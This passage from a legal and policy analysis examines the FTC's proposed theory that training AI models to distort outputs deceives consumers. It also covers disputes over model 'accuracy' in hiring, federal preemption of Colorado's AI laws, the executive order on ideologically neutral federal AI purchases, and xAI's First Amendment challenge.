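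Sayyed also questions whether the problem is as widespread as the FTC suggests. The FTC based its claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts mainly on one Fox News story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He recommends that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies about what they promise and how they train their models.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement or brought a case on this theory. The recent FTC actions reported in the October 13 issue of *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) involved car prices, martial arts franchises, hospital bills and contact lenses.

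### Accurate compared with what?

Many critics object to the word "accuracy" itself. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a language model learns statistical patterns in text. In the strictest technical sense, its accuracy is how well it matches the text it learned from, and that text may be wrong about the world. Developers also can't make a pre-trained model useful without choosing which answers are better. The groups conclude that the FTC has no unaltered, truthful version of a model to protect.

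They go too far when they call accuracy "incoherent" for language models, because a tester can ask a chatbot when a battle took place and check the answer. But the objection is right about a persuasive essay or marriage advice, where no official could identify a single accurate answer. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to what the agency can verify, such as whether a system used the claimed sources.

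Accuracy is also ambiguous in hiring. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that it could mean matching the training data, even when the data is skewed, or matching reality. Suppose an employer has records of 100 past employees from B. Fifty did the job well, but their managers gave good ratings to only 30 of them and to none of the other 50.

| | Agrees with managers' ratings | Agrees with actual performance |
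|---|---|---|
| Model that reproduces the ratings | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Model corrected for the managers' mistakes | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

When a developer corrects the model, it becomes less accurate at predicting managers' opinions but more accurate at identifying good employees, which is presumably what the employer wants. If the FTC measures distortion against the user's objective, as it says it will, the correction should count as an improvement.

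Critics give real examples of the same kind. Massachusetts and the other states cite a genetic risk test that works less well for nonwhite patients because most of the people in its data were white. The ACLU (2026) cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, a difference unrelated to qualifications. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

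The states overstate their case in the other direction when they write that adjusting a model to comply with anti-discrimination law never makes it less accurate. Experiments have shown that training under a group constraint can reduce accuracy, as when Lipton and colleagues' model rejected experienced women with short hair. Whether a correction improves a model depends on whether it fixes an error, and neither the FTC nor the states can determine that in advance for every model.

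### Would state law force a company to deceive?

The FTC's statement also covers state law, because Executive Order 14365 told the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly override such laws. It relies on implied preemption, under which a federal law overrides a conflicting state law even though Congress never said so. Courts find a conflict if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

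Colorado is the FTC's main example. The FTC objected that SB 24-205 imposed broad duties on AI companies to avoid disparate impact, including impact from a customer's foreseeable use of a model. It sees a similar problem in the replacement law, SB 26-189, because a developer could be liable when a customer's use of its product leads to discrimination. A developer might quietly alter its model to reduce that risk, and the FTC says complying with state law would be no defense to deceiving customers.

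That last point is sound, but it doesn't establish a conflict. Sayyed argues that a company can follow Colorado law and tell its customers what it has done. The FTC itself says adequate disclosure prevents deception, and nothing in SB 26-189 forbids a developer from disclosing how it trained a model. A state would create a conflict if it required a change that misled customers and also barred the company from disclosing it.

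SB 26-189 is an especially weak example because it dropped the duty of care and leaves discrimination to Colorado's older civil rights laws. The state attorneys general add that buyers normally expect products to comply with the law. That is plausible for hiring software, since an employer that buys it can be liable for what the software does.

The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle. Arnold & Porter argues that state liability pressures developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. But Title VII already creates much the same pressure, and Section 5 can't preempt Title VII because both are federal statutes. It would be strange to conclude that Congress regarded this pressure as an obstacle when a state creates it, given that Congress created much the same pressure itself.

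The FTC would also have to persuade a judge, because a policy statement doesn't bind anyone and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave little weight to an agency's views on preemption that it had announced without first seeking comments. The FTC did ask for comments, but Sayyed argues that it would need a formal rulemaking, with hearings and judicial review, to create a binding national duty. Some companies may still welcome the theory because it gives them an argument against state laws they dislike.

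FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has taken a narrower view of the agency's powers in the past. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls Ferguson's dissent two years ago from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that the agency was stretching its authority by penalizing a developer for what other people might do with a general tool. His dissent is consistent with the objection to Colorado's law, which can also hold developers responsible for their customers' conduct, but it is harder to reconcile with treating a few slogans as an industry-wide promise.

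### Neutral models for federal agencies

The government has much more freedom over the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
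- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate its answers in favor of an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The order covers language models, so it wouldn't apply if an agency bought a scoring model like the one in the hiring example. As one reason for the principles, the order cites an image generator, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

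Neither principle sets a target for the balance of a model's answers. If a chatbot follows the evidence on the 100 factual questions and its total is 60:40, it satisfies the first principle, and training it to reach 50:50 would violate that principle. The ban on intentionally encoding judgments is also mainly a rule about process, covering what the developer did and whether users can find out. Nobody can train a useful model without making judgments, so the exception for judgments that users can readily discover matters a great deal. A developer that publishes a constitution or specification for how its model should behave has a good argument that it qualifies for this exception.

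The White House budget office followed the same approach in its guidance of December 11, 2025. The guidance requires agencies to get basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies that want more can ask about training, system prompts and the results of bias tests, but they should generally not demand the model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. The guidance does not set a score that a model must reach. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures.

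The rule could still be used to target content. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology, and its list of objectionable ideas includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote. A federal employee might ask a model why two groups have different rates of home ownership and get an answer that cites research on discrimination by lenders. The research might be sound, and the developer might never have trained the model toward any view of the subject. If an agency treated the mere appearance of such an idea as a violation, it would be regulating answers rather than how the developer reached them. Vendors face considerable risk because the order makes them pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract over noncompliance.

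The same three groups strongly oppose the FTC's proposal but concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models that the government buys. An agency may decide what it tells the public through its own tools, just as it may decide what goes in its pamphlets. But the government can't always use its money to control what a recipient says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, an agency could require a neutral model for its own staff but probably could not require the vendor to sell only neutral models to everyone else.

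Developers may find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers, and the government's preferences would then reach the public anyway. A separate system prompt for federal users would avoid some of this, but it would not undo a judgment trained into every version.

### Did Colorado compel Grok's speech?

In its lawsuit, xAI argued that SB 24-205 would have violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what Grok says. Its best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Texas wanted a better balance of views on the platforms, and the Court said it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

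Training a chatbot resembles this in some ways. The ACLU compares OpenAI's published instructions for its models, which cover subjects such as erotica and extremism, with a platform's rules for posts. Both reflect judgments about what is worth saying. But a platform arranges words that people wrote, and a chatbot produces sentences that no one at the company may ever have written or read. *Moody* did not settle whether that difference matters. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made the choice when a company leaves it to a language model.

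Lower courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is its developer's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a companion chatbot's output was speech. Federal courts in California and Hawaii later protected political content that people had made with AI, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). Those people were using AI to express their own views, so the rulings don't establish that a developer speaks through every answer its model gives.

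xAI has a further problem even if Grok's essays are fully protected. SB 24-205 covered decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The ACLU argues that discrimination in such decisions is conduct, even when a computer carries it out. It relies on *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from listing job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The newspaper said that arranging its columns was an editorial choice. The Court treated the arrangement as part of "illegal commercial activity", because it helped employers to discriminate.

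If a newspaper's column headings can count as part of illegal hiring, a score of 0.58 or 0.64 that decides who gets a job can count even more easily. The employer buys the score to choose among applicants, and nobody reads it as xAI's opinion on a public question.

*Chiles v. Salazar*, a Supreme Court decision of March 2026, somewhat helps xAI. Colorado had restricted what licensed counselors could say to clients in talk therapy and defended the law as regulation of professional conduct. The Court held that the law regulated speech based on viewpoint, even though the state called it a regulation of conduct. But the treatment in *Chiles* consisted entirely of talking, while an employer that uses a model to reject someone also takes an action.

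*Moody* also makes it harder to strike down a whole law on free speech grounds. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against the lawful ones. SB 24-205 would mostly have applied to ordinary decisions about applicants and borrowers, so xAI would have struggled to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed the lawful ones.

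A narrower version of xAI's claim is more persuasive. Grok is one general model, so retraining it to treat résumés differently might also change its essays, if Askell and Carlsmith are right that narrow training can have broad effects. A court would have to ask whether Colorado had placed only an incidental burden on speech. xAI could reduce the burden by offering employers a separate version or forbidding them to use Grok for hiring.

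xAI might have its best chance challenging disclosure duties. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court gave governments more room to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. A description of training data or a model's known limits probably qualifies as that kind of information. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. If a state made xAI explain what it regards as algorithmic bias, the company could plausibly argue that the state was forcing it into a political debate.

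### The same argument against federal demands

If a state may not rebalance a chatbot's political answers, the federal government may not either. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the FTC's policy to a hypothetical one for newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few people would call that ordinary consumer protection. The groups add that a later commission could use the same power against answers about climate change or vaccines.

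Groups that often disagree with one another have raised objections of this kind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the FTC is making itself an arbiter of truth and compares the proposal to the agency's February 2026 warning to Apple News. That warning suggested that a company could deceive readers by how it selected news stories, which is very close to the editorial choice that *Moody* protects. The ACLU expects that a government with power over such choices will use it to promote its own views.

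The FTC's best reply is that false advertising has no constitutional protection. According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, the proposal uses rhetoric about ideology, but its legal argument concerns what companies claim about their models, not the models' output. On that reading, the FTC could sue a company that promised never to train a model toward a political goal and then did so. It would prove the case with training records and internal messages, without deciding whether any of the model's answers about taxes were correct.

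That reply is much weaker when the company made no such promise. The FTC would then have to infer a promise from the general nature of a chatbot and show that the company broke it by training for ideology. The FTC could check an answer about the date of a battle against the evidence, but to judge an answer about the causes of poverty, it would need its own view of the best answer. A company that lost such a case could fairly say that the government had punished it for disagreeing.

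The disclaimer doesn't remove this problem because, although a company could describe its goals in its own words, the FTC would judge whether the description was adequate. If a company thought it had corrected a mistake in the data, and officials demanded it say it had put "ideology" ahead of its users, the requirement would be hard to defend as factual and uncontroversial.

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado only on equal protection grounds, so it hasn't had to take a position there on whether training a model is speech. If xAI wins on its speech claim, a company that the FTC later investigates for steering could cite the ruling in its defense.
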